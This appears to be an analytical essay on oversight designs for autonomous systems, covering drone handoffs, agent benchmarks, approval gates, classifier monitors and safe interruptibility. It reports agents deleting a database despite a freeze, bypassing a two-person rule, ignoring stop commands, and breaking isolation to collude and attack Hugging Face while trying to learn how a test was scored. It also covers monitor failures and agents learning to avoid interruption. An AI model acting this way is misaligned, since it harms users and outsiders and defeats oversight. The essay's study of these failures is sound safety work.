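Mishap records are most useful to an observer who wants to forecast totals, like the auditor in the approval-gate example. If the Air Force's 39 drone mishaps a year happen independently, the yearly count should typically vary by about six in either direction. The counts of 43 in fiscal 2011 and 38 in fiscal 2017 are within that range, so a planner could budget for next year's accidents with some confidence.

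The records are much less informative about a single flight. At the Reaper's cumulative rate of 3.5 Class A mishaps per 100,000 hours, a 16-hour flight has about a 0.06% chance of one, so always predicting no mishap would be right more than 99.9% of the time. An aircraft could surprise its crew every hour and still have the same mishap rate, as long as the crew recovered each time.

The number of successful handoffs is also missing. Suppose the average Reaper flight lasted 16 hours and included two handoffs. The fleet would then have completed about 142,000 handoffs in its first 1.14 million flight hours, during which it had about 40 Class A mishaps. Even if handoffs had caused all 40, only about one handoff in 3,500 would have ended in a serious accident. The invented twenty-step office task could tolerate a failure rate of about one in 200, but a failure in that task meant any loss of information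 that spoiled it, which is much more common than a crash.

Handoffs could still be the most dangerous part of the flight. If each takes ten minutes, they fill about 2% of the flying time, so about one of the 40 mishaps would happen during a handoff by chance, and the June 2016 crash alone would not show that handoffs are especially dangerous. But if five of the 40 had happened then, a minute of handoff would be nearly seven times as dangerous as any other minute. Even so, the handoff itself might not be the cause, because crews usually transfer control soon after takeoff or shortly before landing, when there is more to do.

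The recorded causes of accidents depend partly on who assigns them. Nullmeyer and colleagues found that different analysts had blamed human error for from 16% to 67% of the Predator's failures or mishaps. Some analysts counted only serious accidents while others included minor ones, and they defined human error differently.

The loss of a Predator in Afghanistan in March 2013 shows how much room there is for judgment. A weather specialist advised the crew to leave the area by 10:00 because a storm was coming. A base that expected an attack asked for support, so the crew and the specialist agreed to keep the aircraft there up to 30 minutes longer. It left at 10:28, flew into clouds seven minutes later and was soon lost, apparently to lightning. Investigators found that no human factors contributed. Jaussi and Hoffmann suggest that the crew might have left sooner if they had been on board.

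Detailed investigations are also less common for cheap aircraft. Many of the entries Williams used were only one sentence long, and the Army had only recently stopped classing its uncrewed aircraft as vehicles. A brief entry is more likely to mention a failed engine than a confusing display, so the records for cheaper aircraft probably understate problems between people and machines.

Near misses would help fill the gap. They made up 41 of the 95 cases that Tvaryanas and Thompson analyzed. The Altair whose engine stopped during a handoff did not crash, and Williams learned of it through a personal communication. In terms of predictability, it was the same event as the Nogales crash until the crew restarted the engine. A log of every handoff after which an aircraft did something its new crew did not expect would measure predictability far better than a list of crashes.

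## What experiments and incident records show about AI agents

Researchers can give a software agent the same task many times, with and without a person, whereas nobody can fly the Nogales mission again with a different division of control. In the experiments below, a language model or a script plays the person. These simulated users answer at once, so the experiments don't test delays like those that stopped the robotaxis. Most of the studies report only how often agents succeed, but a few repeat each task enough times to measure how much the results vary, which matters more for predictability.

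### Instructions that arrive in pieces

When an agent consults its user, it often learns what the user wants a little at a time. Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, tested how this affects language models. They split instructions from existing tests into pieces, covering six kinds of task, such as writing Python functions, querying databases and solving school math problems. In one split math problem, the user first asks how much profit a man made on a house he bought, repaired and sold, then gives the purchase price, the cost of repairs and the rise in value in separate messages.

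Another model, GPT-4o-mini, played the user. It had all the pieces of the instruction and revealed at most one per turn, choosing whichever best fit the conversation. The model under test could attempt an answer on any turn and was scored on its best attempt. This rule favors the split version, because a model given the whole instruction at once has only one try.

The researchers used several control conditions to find out what caused any difference.

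| Condition | What the model receives | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Full | The original instruction in one message | The baseline |
| Concatenated | All the pieces in one message, as a list | Whether the rewording does harm |
| Split | One piece per turn | The effect of staging the information |
| Recap | One piece per turn, then all of them again at the end | Whether a final summary repairs the damage |
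| Snowball | A new piece each turn, with all the earlier ones repeated | Whether constant reminders help |

The study ran the first three conditions ten times per instruction on each of 15 models, for more than 200,000 conversations in total. Average performance was 39% lower with split instructions than with full ones. When all the pieces were in a single message, models kept 95% of their performance with full instructions, so the rewording explains little of the loss.

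Because of the ten runs, the study also measures spread. For each instruction, with scores from 0 to 100:

unreliability = 90th percentile of the scores − 10th percentile of the scores

Splitting the instructions widened the gap between good and bad runs by 112% on average, to about 50 points. The 90th percentile score, which represents a good run, fell by only 16%. The models could still do most of the tasks, but the same instruction now led to a good result on one run and a bad one on the next, whereas a less capable model would have failed the same tasks every time.

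In four of the six kinds of task, each answer is either right or wrong. With the usual way of computing percentiles, the gap for one instruction on these tasks is 100 if at least two of the ten runs succeed and at least two fail, and close to zero otherwise. An average gap of 50 therefore means that about half the instructions produced such mixed results.

Stronger models were more consistent when given full instructions, but all 15 models were about equally erratic when the instructions were split. Setting the temperature to zero still left a gap of about 30 points, because a tiny difference in an early reply can change everything after it. In a smaller test of two models, splitting an instruction into just two pieces was enough to make them erratic.

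Laban and colleagues trace it partly to premature answers. Models tended to guess at missing details, propose a complete solution and then build on it even after new information showed it was wrong. The recap and snowball conditions helped but did not restore full performance. Warning the model that the instruction would arrive in pieces improved results by only about 1%. The researchers advise users whose conversation has gone wrong to start a new one and put all the requirements in the first message.

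This experiment is the most direct evidence that involving a user over several turns can make a model's results more variable. But it varies only the timing of the information the model receives. The model has the same authority in every condition and never needs permission. When a user just says yes at an approval gate, the agent learns no new requirements, and the study doesn't show whether that kind of pause does any harm.

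The full instruction is also an unrealistic baseline for some users. The traveler in the flight example may not have thought about early departures until the agent asked. Without a conversation, such a user would give an incomplete instruction, which would probably produce worse results than the split version. The models in the study date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may handle split instructions better.

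### When the user holds some of the controls

*τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to restricting an agent's authority. Its agents do technical support for a phone company. An agent can look up a customer's account and turn on roaming, but only the customer can restart the phone or switch off airplane mode. GPT-4.1 played the customer and had its own software tools to operate a simulated phone.

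The researchers compared this shared control with a version in which the agent operated everything itself. With shared control, the success rate was 18 percentage points lower for GPT-4.1 and 25 points lower for o4-mini, another OpenAI model. Each agent attempted all 114 tasks four times in each version.

The agents differed in information as well as control. The one working alone received a written summary of the problem and of what would count as success, which the other had to find out by asking. The simulated customer also made an error that ruled out success in three of 50 conversations checked. Such errors could account for at most about a third of GPT-4.1's loss. The gap was also smaller on long tasks, where agents often failed even with all the tools.

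An agent can succeed less often without becoming harder to predict. GPT-4.1 solved 34% of the tasks with shared control and, by implication, about 52% alone. If an observer knows only the overall success rate p, the expected squared error of their forecast is p(1 − p), which is 0.22 with shared control and 0.25 alone. Sharing control therefore made GPT-4.1 less successful but slightly more predictable to that observer. For o4-mini, the error rose from about 0.22 alone to 0.24 with shared control.

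Barres and colleagues report how often agents succeed on several attempts in a row, but only for the ordinary version of each test. Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded on a single run about as often on the phone tasks as on airline tasks in which the customer has no tools, but its chance of succeeding on every attempt fell faster on the phone tasks as the number of attempts grew. This suggests that shared control makes results less consistent, though the phone and airline tasks also differ in other ways.

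Leading models of 2026 score about 99% on the phone tasks when control is shared. An agent working alone could score at most about one percentage point higher, so the penalty for sharing control has almost disappeared on this test. This is good evidence that sharing control doesn't have to reduce performance much, though the high scores may partly reflect developers preparing their models for a well-known test.

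The simulated customer is also unusually cooperative, because Barres and colleagues designed it to do little except follow the agent's requests. Even so, the 2025 models tended to do worse with a customer described as a 64-year-old retired librarian flustered by technical terms than with a patient office administrator. A real customer may also press the wrong switch and report that they pressed the right one.

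### Tasks on which a person helps

The best evidence for involving people comes from *HAS-BENCH* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2026). It adapts 397 tasks from earlier tests so that a person often has something to contribute, such as a hidden preference, a correction or the right to authorize an action. The tasks cover customer service, coding, research planning and bargaining.

In one task, a customer wanted to switch to the cheapest flights leaving a day later. When the agent worked alone, it kept the customer in business class and changed the booking without permission. When it worked as an equal partner, it asked which cabin the customer wanted, confirmed the new flights, got permission and correctly booked economy.

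Averaged over five models, equal partnership raised the success rate by 8.4 percentage points. The headline figure of 65.4% is the highest share of previously failed tasks that agents completed with a partner. It comes from one model, GPT-4.1, which succeeded on 17 of the 26 research tasks it had failed alone. The number of tasks GPT-4.1 solved alone but failed with a partner can also be calculated from the published percentages.

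| Type of task | Tasks | Solved alone | Solved with a partner | Rescued by the partner | Lost with the partner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 31 | 5 | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| Bargaining | 27 | 2 | 9 | 7 | 0 |
| Coding | 115 | 45 | 60 | 24 | 9 |
| Research | 30 | 4 | 20 | 17 | 1 |
| Retail | 94 | 32 | 40 | 16 | 8 |
| Telecom | 100 | 2 | 9 | 7 | 0 |
| All | 397 | 90 | 141 | 73 | 22 |

With a partner, GPT-4.1 completed more than three tasks it had previously failed for each one it newly failed, a clear overall benefit. But it failed about a quarter of the tasks it could already do without a partner, including four of the five airline tasks. Wu and colleagues ran each task only once per condition, so some of the gains and losses may be ordinary variation between runs. The smallest model, Llama-3.1-8B, gained almost nothing, apparently because it could not use the help.

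The results also support approval gates. In 35 of the tasks, some actions required permission. Equal partnership raised the share of these tasks with no unauthorized action by an average of 26.9 percentage points. For GPT-4.1, that share was 100% when the person could only approve, refuse or take over actions, and 51% when the person could only answer clarifying questions. An observer could therefore predict much better with the gate whether the agent would act without permission.

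Giving the person a larger role had mixed effects. Wu and colleagues tested GPT-4.1 on coding and research at the next level up from equal partnership, which they describe as led by the human. In practice, the simulated user volunteered a prepared piece of information at a fixed point in the task, which is closer to an early hint than to greater authority. Coding success rose from 52% to 63%, but research success only from 67% to 70%. Across both, the change led to success on 27 tasks that the equal partners had failed and failure on 13 that they had solved.

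A language model reviewed the 13 losses. It attributed seven, including six in research, to information that came too early, and the other six, mostly in coding, to redundant or distracting input. It attributed none to misleading information or an unrelated mistake by the agent. This result is suspiciously tidy, because each task ran only once and at least some of the 13 would probably have gone wrong on a second attempt anyway. Still, the explanation is plausible, and it suggests that the timing of human input matters as well as its content.

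The simulated user's personality also affected the agent's success. The researchers kept the agent, tasks and permissions the same, but varied whether the user was, for example, assertive, passive or impatient. The gap in success between the best and worst of three personalities was 22 points in coding, 33 in research and 63 in bargaining, but under 7 in customer service. Not knowing what kind of person is supervising a bargaining agent therefore adds to an observer's uncertainty, as did not knowing whether the approver was present.

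GPT-4.1 simulated the person in the main experiment. On 60 of the tasks, Wu and colleagues replaced it with three other models in turn, and the agent did better with each of them than it did alone. Human reviewers checked whether a sample of the tasks was realistic, but no human took part in the tasks.

### Interrupting an agent at work

A user watching an agent can also step in without being asked. Zou, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *When Users Change Their Mind*, tested this on 165 web tasks, such as shopping and finding directions. A language model rewrote each task as an opening request and a later message that added a requirement, corrected a mistake or withdrew a condition. The message arrived after about 60% of the number of steps the agent had taken when it was not interrupted.

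When the message added a requirement, each model solved between 27 and 70 tasks that it had failed without the message, and failed between one and five that it had solved. The gains are unsurprising, since the researchers designed the messages to contain information that the task required, and the uninterrupted agents never received it. The losses are more informative. The six models together solved 105 tasks without the message and failed 20 of those when it arrived. Claude Opus 4.5 lost one of 22, while Mistral Large 3 lost five of 14. With numbers this small, some of the variation may again be due to chance.

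On average, the interruption changed the number of actions by no more than one, but the few lost tasks could take many more. Claude Sonnet 4.5 lost four tasks and averaged about 22 extra actions in them before failing.

In one failure that Zou and colleagues describe, an agent was comparing walking and driving times to a university when the user added that the trip should start at Randyland, a museum in Pittsburgh. The agent could acknowledge the message and still leave the old starting point in the form, so its answer was about the wrong trip. The successful agent changed the form and recalculated the route. The failed agent resembles the ground stations that kept a setting from before a handoff.

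*DeskCraft* (Wang, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on desktop programs for work such as video editing and 3D design. In each of 386 standard tasks, the agent received one instruction. In 152 interactive tasks, a simulated user sent further messages after a set number of steps, when the agent asked a question, or when it reported that it had finished. GPT-5.4 completed 31.6% of the standard tasks and 27.6% of the interactive ones.

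That gap is weak evidence of a penalty, because the researchers built the interactive tasks from the medium and long standard tasks, which are harder. GPT-5.4 completed 40.7% of the medium tasks and 9.5% of the long ones, so its 27.6% on the interactive tasks is about what one would expect from a mixture of the two without any interaction. Another model, Kimi-K2.5, did slightly better on the interactive tasks (24.0%) than on the standard ones (20.3%).

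The study also repeated some tasks six times with a newer version, Kimi-K2.6. The model solved 28.7% of the standard tasks on a single run and 45.6% at least once in six runs, compared with 27.0% and 38.8% of the interactive tasks. If the single-run figures average all six runs, the model succeeded 63% of the time on the standard tasks it solved at least once, and 70% of the time on the interactive ones. By this rough measure, the interactive results were no more erratic than the standard ones, unlike in Laban and colleagues' experiment. The comparison covers only one model, and the two sets of tasks differ.

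Both models did best when the user gave a specific correction, and worse when the user interrupted and the agent had to change its plan. Correcting an agent at the end of a stage may therefore hurt its performance less than interrupting it in the middle of one.

### Asking too much and too little

The agents in *DeskCraft* did worst on tasks where they needed to ask for missing information. They could ask but rarely did, and guessed instead. A user who relies on such an agent to hand back control when it is uncertain would often not hear about the uncertainty until the agent had already made a mistake.

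Other models have the opposite fault and ask questions when the request is already clear. *Human Interventions as Labels* (Zavattari, Tommasi and Prencipe, 2026) tested small models on one-line requests in a workspace with three items. When told to ship the draft addressed to Sam, a model would often ask which draft the user meant, even though only one was addressed to Sam. The paper reports needless questions on 82–93% of clear requests.

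This range is weak evidence about AI agents in general. The researchers were studying needless questions, so they selected models that often asked them and excluded those that always or never did. Five of 13 model families qualified, including Microsoft's Phi-4, which asked needlessly only about 36% of the time. All five are small open models, far weaker than the leading agents.

An agent that asks a question on about 90% of clear requests is easy to plan for. If an observer knows that rate, their forecast of whether the agent will ask on the next clear request has an expected squared error of 0.09, compared with 0.23 for Phi-4. But constant questions take up a lot of the user's time, and if many such agents share one supervisor, they can also create a long queue, as the robotaxis did.

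Zavattari and colleagues found signs that most of these models could distinguish clear requests from ambiguous ones. In four of the five families, a simple statistical test on the model's internal activity could identify whether the request was ambiguous, even when the model went on to ask a question. Changing a different part of that activity made the models act directly in 72–100% of cases where they would have asked needlessly. An instruction in the prompt, by contrast, increased the burden on the simulated supervisor. Better detection of ambiguity might therefore not stop the needless questions.

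A related fault had a simpler cause. In 45–67% of cases in early tests, three models repeated a question that the user had already answered, because the surrounding software had not shown them their own earlier question. Once it did, the repetition stopped, without any change to the agent's autonomy.

### What the agent working alone already knew

Much of the apparent conflict between the results of these experiments on whether people help comes from what the researchers told the agent that worked alone.

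| Study | What the agent working alone had | Change in success when the user took part | Does it measure spread? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laban and colleagues | The complete instruction | 39% lower | Yes, in both conditions |
| Barres and colleagues | A summary of the problem and every tool | 18 and 25 points lower | Only for the ordinary version |
| Wu and colleagues | Often less than the user knew | 8.4 points higher on average | No |
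| Zou and colleagues, added requirements | An incomplete request | 13 to 42 points higher | No |
| *DeskCraft* | A complete instruction, for different tasks | No fair comparison | For one model |

Bringing in a user raised success when the user had something the agent lacked but, at least for the models of 2025, lowered it when the agent already had what it needed. Both results are compatible with a simple design rule that the agent should collect what it needs from the user before it starts and then work on its own. The rule has exceptions, however, because in Wu and colleagues' research tasks some information did harm when it arrived too early.

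There is less evidence about predictability. Only Laban and colleagues compare the spread of results with and without a conversation, and they find it is much larger with one. None of the five studies gives two agents the same information, requires only one to get permission, and repeats each task enough times to compare the spread. An experiment that did all this would directly test the argument about approval gates, particularly if real people gave the permission and took as long as they normally do.

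### Incidents at low and high autonomy

Unlike the experiments, incident records involve real people and consequences. Wang and colleagues drew their 695 incidents from 3,754 records in two public databases. They searched for agent products by name, removed duplicates, and checked each case against its news sources. They sorted the failures into twelve types, such as an agent doing more than the user asked or an error that nobody noticed in time. One incident could belong to several types.

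An incident counted as low autonomy if a person took part in each of the agent's contributions, and as high autonomy if the agent led the work and the person only delegated, approved or watched. An agent behind an approval gate can therefore count as highly autonomous, so the two groups do not correspond to agents with and without gates. Two researchers independently classified a fifth of the cases and agreed almost perfectly.

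The table gives shares for six of the twelve types, all of which occurred in both groups.

| Type of failure | Share of 453 low-autonomy incidents | Share of 242 high-autonomy incidents |
|---|---|---|
| The agent does more than the user asked | 38% | 38% |
| Nobody notices the error in time | 25% | 16% |
| There is no time to intervene | 1% | 22% |
| The agent's permissions extend beyond their original purpose | 4% | 12% |
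| An attempt to stop the agent or hand over fails | 6% | 7% |
| Nobody can repair the damage | 5% | 8% |

These are shares of reported incidents only, but the third row makes sense because a person who takes part in every step can usually object before anything happens.

Failures of the same type also differed between the two groups. Irreparable failures, for example, were usually statements at low autonomy and more often actions at high autonomy. In one low-autonomy case, Microsoft's Copilot falsely said that a German journalist had committed the crimes he had reported on, and the claim came back three days after its removal. In a high-autonomy case, Google's coding agent Antigravity was supposed to clear one project's temporary files but deleted an entire drive partition. The command bypassed the recycle bin, and attempts to recover the files largely failed.

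High-autonomy failures also affected people who had nothing to do with the agent. One agent was exploring a booking system for its user when it removed a stranger from a waiting list and could not put them back. In another case, a Meta employee saw an agent deleting the contents of her inbox and used her phone to tell it repeatedly to stop, but it continued until she reached her computer and ended the program. By then it had deleted more than 200 emails. Many oversight designs depend on a person being able to stop the agent, which she could not do from her phone.

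Wang and colleagues argue that lowering autonomy changes the form of a failure without preventing it. Their data support the first half of this claim better than the second. Every type of failure occurred in both groups, but this doesn't show that failures were equally common in both, because the number of successful tasks is unknown. The Reaper's mishap records also omit successful handoffs. If failures with less autonomy are easier to undo and affect fewer people, that is a good reason to restrict agents even if the number of failures stays the same.

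### Replit, Kiro and OpenAI's agents

In July 2025, Replit's coding agent deleted a production database after the founder of the company that owned it had told the agent several times to change nothing. Anyone who knew about this instruction would have predicted no changes, and would have been more surprised by the deletion than someone who expected the agent to work as usual.

The freeze probably did not cause the deletion, so the case doesn't show that restricting the agent made its behavior less predictable. It does show that an unenforced restriction can make a person's forecast worse if they trust it. The founder's prediction would have been correct if the agent had been technically unable to write to the database.

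Amazon's Kiro used an engineer's access to bypass an enforced two-person rule. It decided to fix a bug by deleting and rebuilding a whole environment, and no second person had to agree. According to Wang and colleagues, this was at least the second such disruption in a few months, and Amazon tightened its review requirements only afterward.

This case supports human checks, since a second reviewer would probably have questioned a plan to delete the environment. But the company had such a check and could not rely on it, because the agent, Kiro, got its permissions from a person to whom the rule applied differently. Predicting Kiro's behavior required knowing whose access it was using, which was much harder to see than the rule.

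The strongest recent case against wide autonomy involves agents that acted without human supervision. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) that hundreds of agents that were supposed to work in isolation had communicated with one another and joined the attack. They appeared to do so mainly to find out how the test was scored.

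An approval gate on outside connections might have revealed the plan early, if a reviewer had understood the requests and had time to read them. Without a gate, large numbers of agents acted in a way the test's designers had evidently not planned for, and harmed a company outside the test. Human checks add delays and misunderstandings, but these are much easier to anticipate than what the agents did. Isolation was also a fixed limit on the agents, and an observer who trusted it would have been as wrong as the founder who trusted the freeze.

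## Approval gates, fixed limits and monitoring compared

Suppose a country changes its postal codes, and a company tells an agent to correct the addresses of 600 affected customers in a database of 40,000. The agent takes one second per record and gets 30 of the 600 addresses wrong, for instance because a customer has moved. The company can supervise this job in several ways, and its choice affects what can go wrong and who can predict how the job will end. (The numbers are invented.)

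### One task under four designs

With an approval gate on every change to the database, a supervisor spends ten seconds on each of 600 requests. Under fixed limits, the agent uses an account that can change only the address fields of the 600 listed customers. Under monitoring, the agent works freely while a supervisor watches a log and can stop it. With handoff on uncertainty, the agent passes the 60 addresses it is least sure of to the supervisor, who spends a minute looking up each one.

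| | Approve every write | Fixed limits | Monitor and interrupt | Hand off when uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modes | Working, waiting | Working | Working, stopped | Working, waiting |
| Pauses for a person | 600 | None | Only if the supervisor presses stop | 60 |
| Time with the supervisor present | 110 minutes | 10 minutes | 10 minutes | 70 minutes |
| Time if the supervisor leaves for an hour | Up to 170 minutes | 10 minutes | 10 minutes, with nobody watching | Up to 130 minutes |
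| What the design rules out in advance | Any write the supervisor has not accepted | Any change outside the 600 address fields | Nothing | Nothing |

With the approval gate, the supervisor knows exactly what the agent will write next, but a colleague who needs the new addresses for a mailing is much less sure when the agent will finish. The finishing time depends on when the supervisor takes a break.

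Under fixed limits, the colleague can predict the finishing time to within minutes. Anyone who has read the account's permissions also knows that payment details and the other 39,400 customers' records are safe. But all 30 wrong addresses go into the database. The company could add a rule that rejects any postal code missing from the official list, which would catch typing errors but not a valid code for the wrong street. The agent also cannot merge two records for the same customer.

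How much damage monitoring prevents depends on speed:

bad writes before the stop = writes per second × seconds to notice and press stop

If an agent making one write a second starts putting codes in the wrong column and the supervisor needs 20 seconds to react, 20 records need repair. An agent making 100 writes a second would finish the job in six seconds, before the supervisor could react. Stopping partway also leaves some records with new codes and some with old ones, so whoever takes over needs a list of the records that were changed.

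Handoff on uncertainty is the hardest of these designs for the colleague to forecast if the agent has no fixed quota of 60 and asks whenever its confidence falls below some level. The finishing time then depends on how often the agent is unsure as well as on whether the supervisor is there.

### How people answer approval requests

Approval gates work only if the supervisor reads the requests, though in theory they seem the strongest of the three controls. In March 2026, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users of its coding agent accepted 93% of permission prompts. By August the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

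If 97% of commands are harmless, a careful reviewer will accept 97% of them, so a high acceptance rate doesn't prove that people are careless. An experiment in Anthropic's August article is better evidence. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers to work in a coding environment and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what.

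Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused the command. Testers refused about 17% of the time early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's automatic check, a classifier that reviews commands in place of the user, blocked 937 of the same commands (89%), including 800 that testers had approved. Testers refused only six commands that the classifier had let through, so adding the human check to the automatic one would have raised the number caught from 937 to 943.

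If the database supervisor caught wrong addresses at the testers' rates, they would find about two of the 30 in 100 minutes of work. They might do even worse, since a wrong postal code is harder to notice than a dangerous command. But the testers had nothing at stake, and a supervisor who will have to answer angry customers may read more closely. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in showing that its agents can run without interruptions.

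A supervisor who approves 97% of requests is easy to predict, with an expected squared error of about 0.03. But a gate that approves almost everything rules out very little, and the agent still has to wait for each decision. The system keeps most of the gate's uncertainty about timing and gets few of its benefits.

People seem to give more thought to approving a plan than to approving a single action. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans they are asked to approve, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. This may be partly because people have more opinions about plans than about commands. Still, a supervisor who reviews one plan for the postal codes has a realistic chance of noticing that it writes to the wrong column.

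Many users also remove the gate themselves. By June 2026, about half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some commands run without approval, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips permission prompts. An auditor who read only a company's policy requiring approval for every command could badly misjudge what its agents do without permission.

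### A classifier in place of the approver

The automatic mode that Anthropic has since made the default combines several kinds of restriction. As Anthropic describes the original version, a fixed list allows harmless actions such as reading files, and the agent may edit files inside the project. A classifier, itself a language model, judges everything else. If its first, quick decision is to block an action, it examines the action again more carefully. It receives the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, which might lead it to approve something dangerous.

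In Anthropic's tests, the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions and missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted. In most of the misses the engineers examined, the classifier identified the danger but mistook something in the session for the user's consent. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) has not clearly agreed to overwriting the project's history. Anthropic calls the mode a substantial improvement for people who had turned off all checks, but "arguably a regression" for people who review every action carefully.

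An automatic check is always available, so it removes the long and uncertain wait for a person, but it brings back some of the complexity of modes. After the check blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user, or exits if it is running without a user interface.

The automatic mode also suspends the broadest user-written rules for skipping prompts, then restores them when the user leaves the mode. A developer who once allowed all Python commands and forgot about it might switch from automatic to manual approval to be more careful. Python commands would then run without any check, whereas the classifier would have reviewed them in automatic mode. Pilots were surprised by the same kind of hidden dependence on mode. Showing users which rules are in force would help.

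Anthropic also compared sessions from real work that its safety systems had flagged for review. Of those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in automatic mode. The difference is in the same direction as in the experiment, but users chose the mode themselves, so the tasks may have differed.

### When and why people step in

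Experienced users of Claude Code tend to interrupt the agent instead of approving each action. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* gives a more cautious interpretation of Anthropic's figures on this than the company does, saying that experienced users "don't intervene much more often". They don't interrupt about 91% of turns, and the data can't be used to tell whether they were watching.

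In Anthropic's February 2026 study, users most often interrupted an agent to supply missing technical context or a correction (32% of cases). In 17% of cases the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 5% the user had changed the requirements. On the company's interface for outside developers, 87% of actions in the simplest tasks had some human involvement, compared with 67% in complex ones. People are therefore less involved in complex tasks, where an agent's behavior is probably harder to foresee.

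In *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* (2026), Guo, Arangarajan and colleagues recorded 20 people who each did 20 web tasks with an agent they could pause or override. On the ten tasks everyone shared, the agent took 7.1 steps on average and the person 1.6. People stepped in to correct errors, to get the agent past difficult pages, and to enforce preferences they often had not stated beforehand. A participant who asked for toothpaste might think about the brand only when the agent chose the wrong one.

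This is a good argument for monitoring, since neither a fixed limit nor a long first message can contain a preference the user hasn't thought of yet. But people differed greatly in how they used their right to intervene. Guo and colleagues sorted them into four groups:

- people who rarely stepped in at all
- people who stepped in briefly and returned control to the agent
- people who alternated with the agent throughout the task
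- people who stepped in late and finished the task themselves

An observer has to know who is monitoring a task to predict how it will end. The boundaries between the groups are rough because there were only 20 participants, but similar differences appeared when Wu and colleagues varied the personality of a simulated user.

Guo and colleagues also tested whether language models could predict, at each step, whether the user was about to intervene. People intervened at about 15% of the steps, so always predicting "no" was right 85.3% of the time. Claude 4 Sonnet was right 68.1% of the time and GPT-4o 74.1%. Training on the recordings raised the accuracy of a smaller model, Gemma 27B, from 23.9% to 85.3%, which is no better than always predicting "no".

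Accuracy is a poor measure because interventions are rare, so the researchers also used the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if a model finds most interventions without many false alarms. The trained model scored 0.30, and a rule that predicted an intervention at every step scored 0.26. Newer models may do better. In a later trial, 16 people rated an agent that used these predictions 36.8% higher than the original agent, though only four of them had used both versions.

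### Why calibration limits handoff on uncertainty

An agent that hands over when it is uncertain has to forecast its own errors. A sensible agent with confidence c in an address would ask if:

(1 − c) × cost of a wrong address > cost of a question

If a wrong address wastes 20 minutes of the company's time and a question takes one, the agent should ask whenever its confidence c is below 95%. If it reports 97% confidence in a group of addresses but only 85% are right, it won't ask about any of them, although the expected loss on each is 0.15 × 20 = 3 minutes. An underconfident agent asks about addresses it has almost certainly got right.

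An agent could be perfectly calibrated and still have no basis for choosing which addresses to ask about, for example if it reported 95% confidence in all 600. That choice depends on its discrimination, or how well its confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. The next table shows how many of the 30 wrong addresses would be among the 60 it hands over, assuming that its confidence scores for right and wrong addresses follow two bell curves of the same width.

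| Discrimination | Wrong addresses among the 60 handed over |
|---|---|
| 0.5 (chance) | 3 |
| 0.75 | About 10 |
| 0.9 | About 19 |
| 1 (perfect) | 30 |

Even at 0.9, the agent enters about 11 wrong addresses into the database without asking about them. The supervisor sees only the questions, and might reasonably but wrongly assume that the other 540 addresses are all correct.

On open-ended tasks, newer models have not improved at discrimination, which is how well an agent's confidence separates its successes from its failures. Rabanser and colleagues measured this after the agent had finished, but an agent that hands tasks to a person when it is unsure has to judge its chances before acting, when it knows less. This kind of handoff is therefore probably least reliable on unfamiliar tasks, where a company would most like to use it.

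### Agents that learn from interruptions

Unlike the agent described so far, one that learns from experience may change its behavior because people interrupt it. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) gives the example of a warehouse robot that earns a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying boxes in from outside. It rains half the time, and when it does, a person shuts the robot down and carries it inside. This reduces the average reward for carrying boxes to 0.5, ignoring the time it takes to go out. The robot therefore learns to stay indoors, although its owner never meant to discourage it from fetching boxes.

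Interruptibility in this sense is part of corrigibility, the larger problem of how to build an advanced agent that lets its creators correct their mistakes. Yudkowsky (2017), in *Interruptibility*, writes that if you interrupt an agent, "it must not learn to avoid future interruptions."

Orseau and Armstrong treat an interruption as a temporary replacement of the agent's policy, its rule for choosing actions. Let I be the probability that the situation calls for an interruption and θ the probability that the agent then obeys. The interrupted agent chooses an action with probability:

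θI × (probability under the interruption policy) + (1 − θI) × (probability under its own policy)

The interruption policy might be to stand still, for example. An agent's own policy is safely interruptible if, for every rule about when to interrupt and every interruption policy, some sequence of θ rising to 1 makes the following gap shrink to zero over time:

value of the best possible policy − value of the agent's own policy

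The calculation starts from the situations that the interrupted agent reaches, but it assumes that nobody will interrupt the agent again. Under this definition, interruptions may slow the agent's learning but must not permanently bias what it learns. A weaker version requires only that the gap disappear on average.

Whether an agent meets this definition depends on how it learns. Q-learning and Sarsa are two standard algorithms for learning by trial and error. Both keep a score for each action in each situation and adjust it toward a target:

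Q-learning: reward now + γ × (highest score among the next actions)

Sarsa: reward now + γ × (score of the action the agent actually takes next)

The discount γ makes later rewards count for less. If a person forces the next action, Sarsa uses that action in its target, while Q-learning uses the best available action.

Orseau and Armstrong's proof uses a small example with γ = 0.5. An agent can earn 0.9 at every step by staying where it is, which is worth 0.9 + 0.45 + 0.225 + … = 1.8. It can also move to a place where it would earn 1 at every step without interruptions, which would be worth 2. But a supervisor there interrupts it at least half the time, and it earns nothing on interrupted steps. Even if the interruptions affected only the next step, moving would be worth at most 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.75, less than the 1.8 for staying.

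Sarsa's value estimates include the effect of interruptions, so it learns to stay put and never goes where the supervisor could stop it. Q-learning still moves because its estimates exclude that effect. Sarsa can be fixed with a small change, which is to use an action drawn from its own policy, instead of the forced action, in the update target after an interruption.

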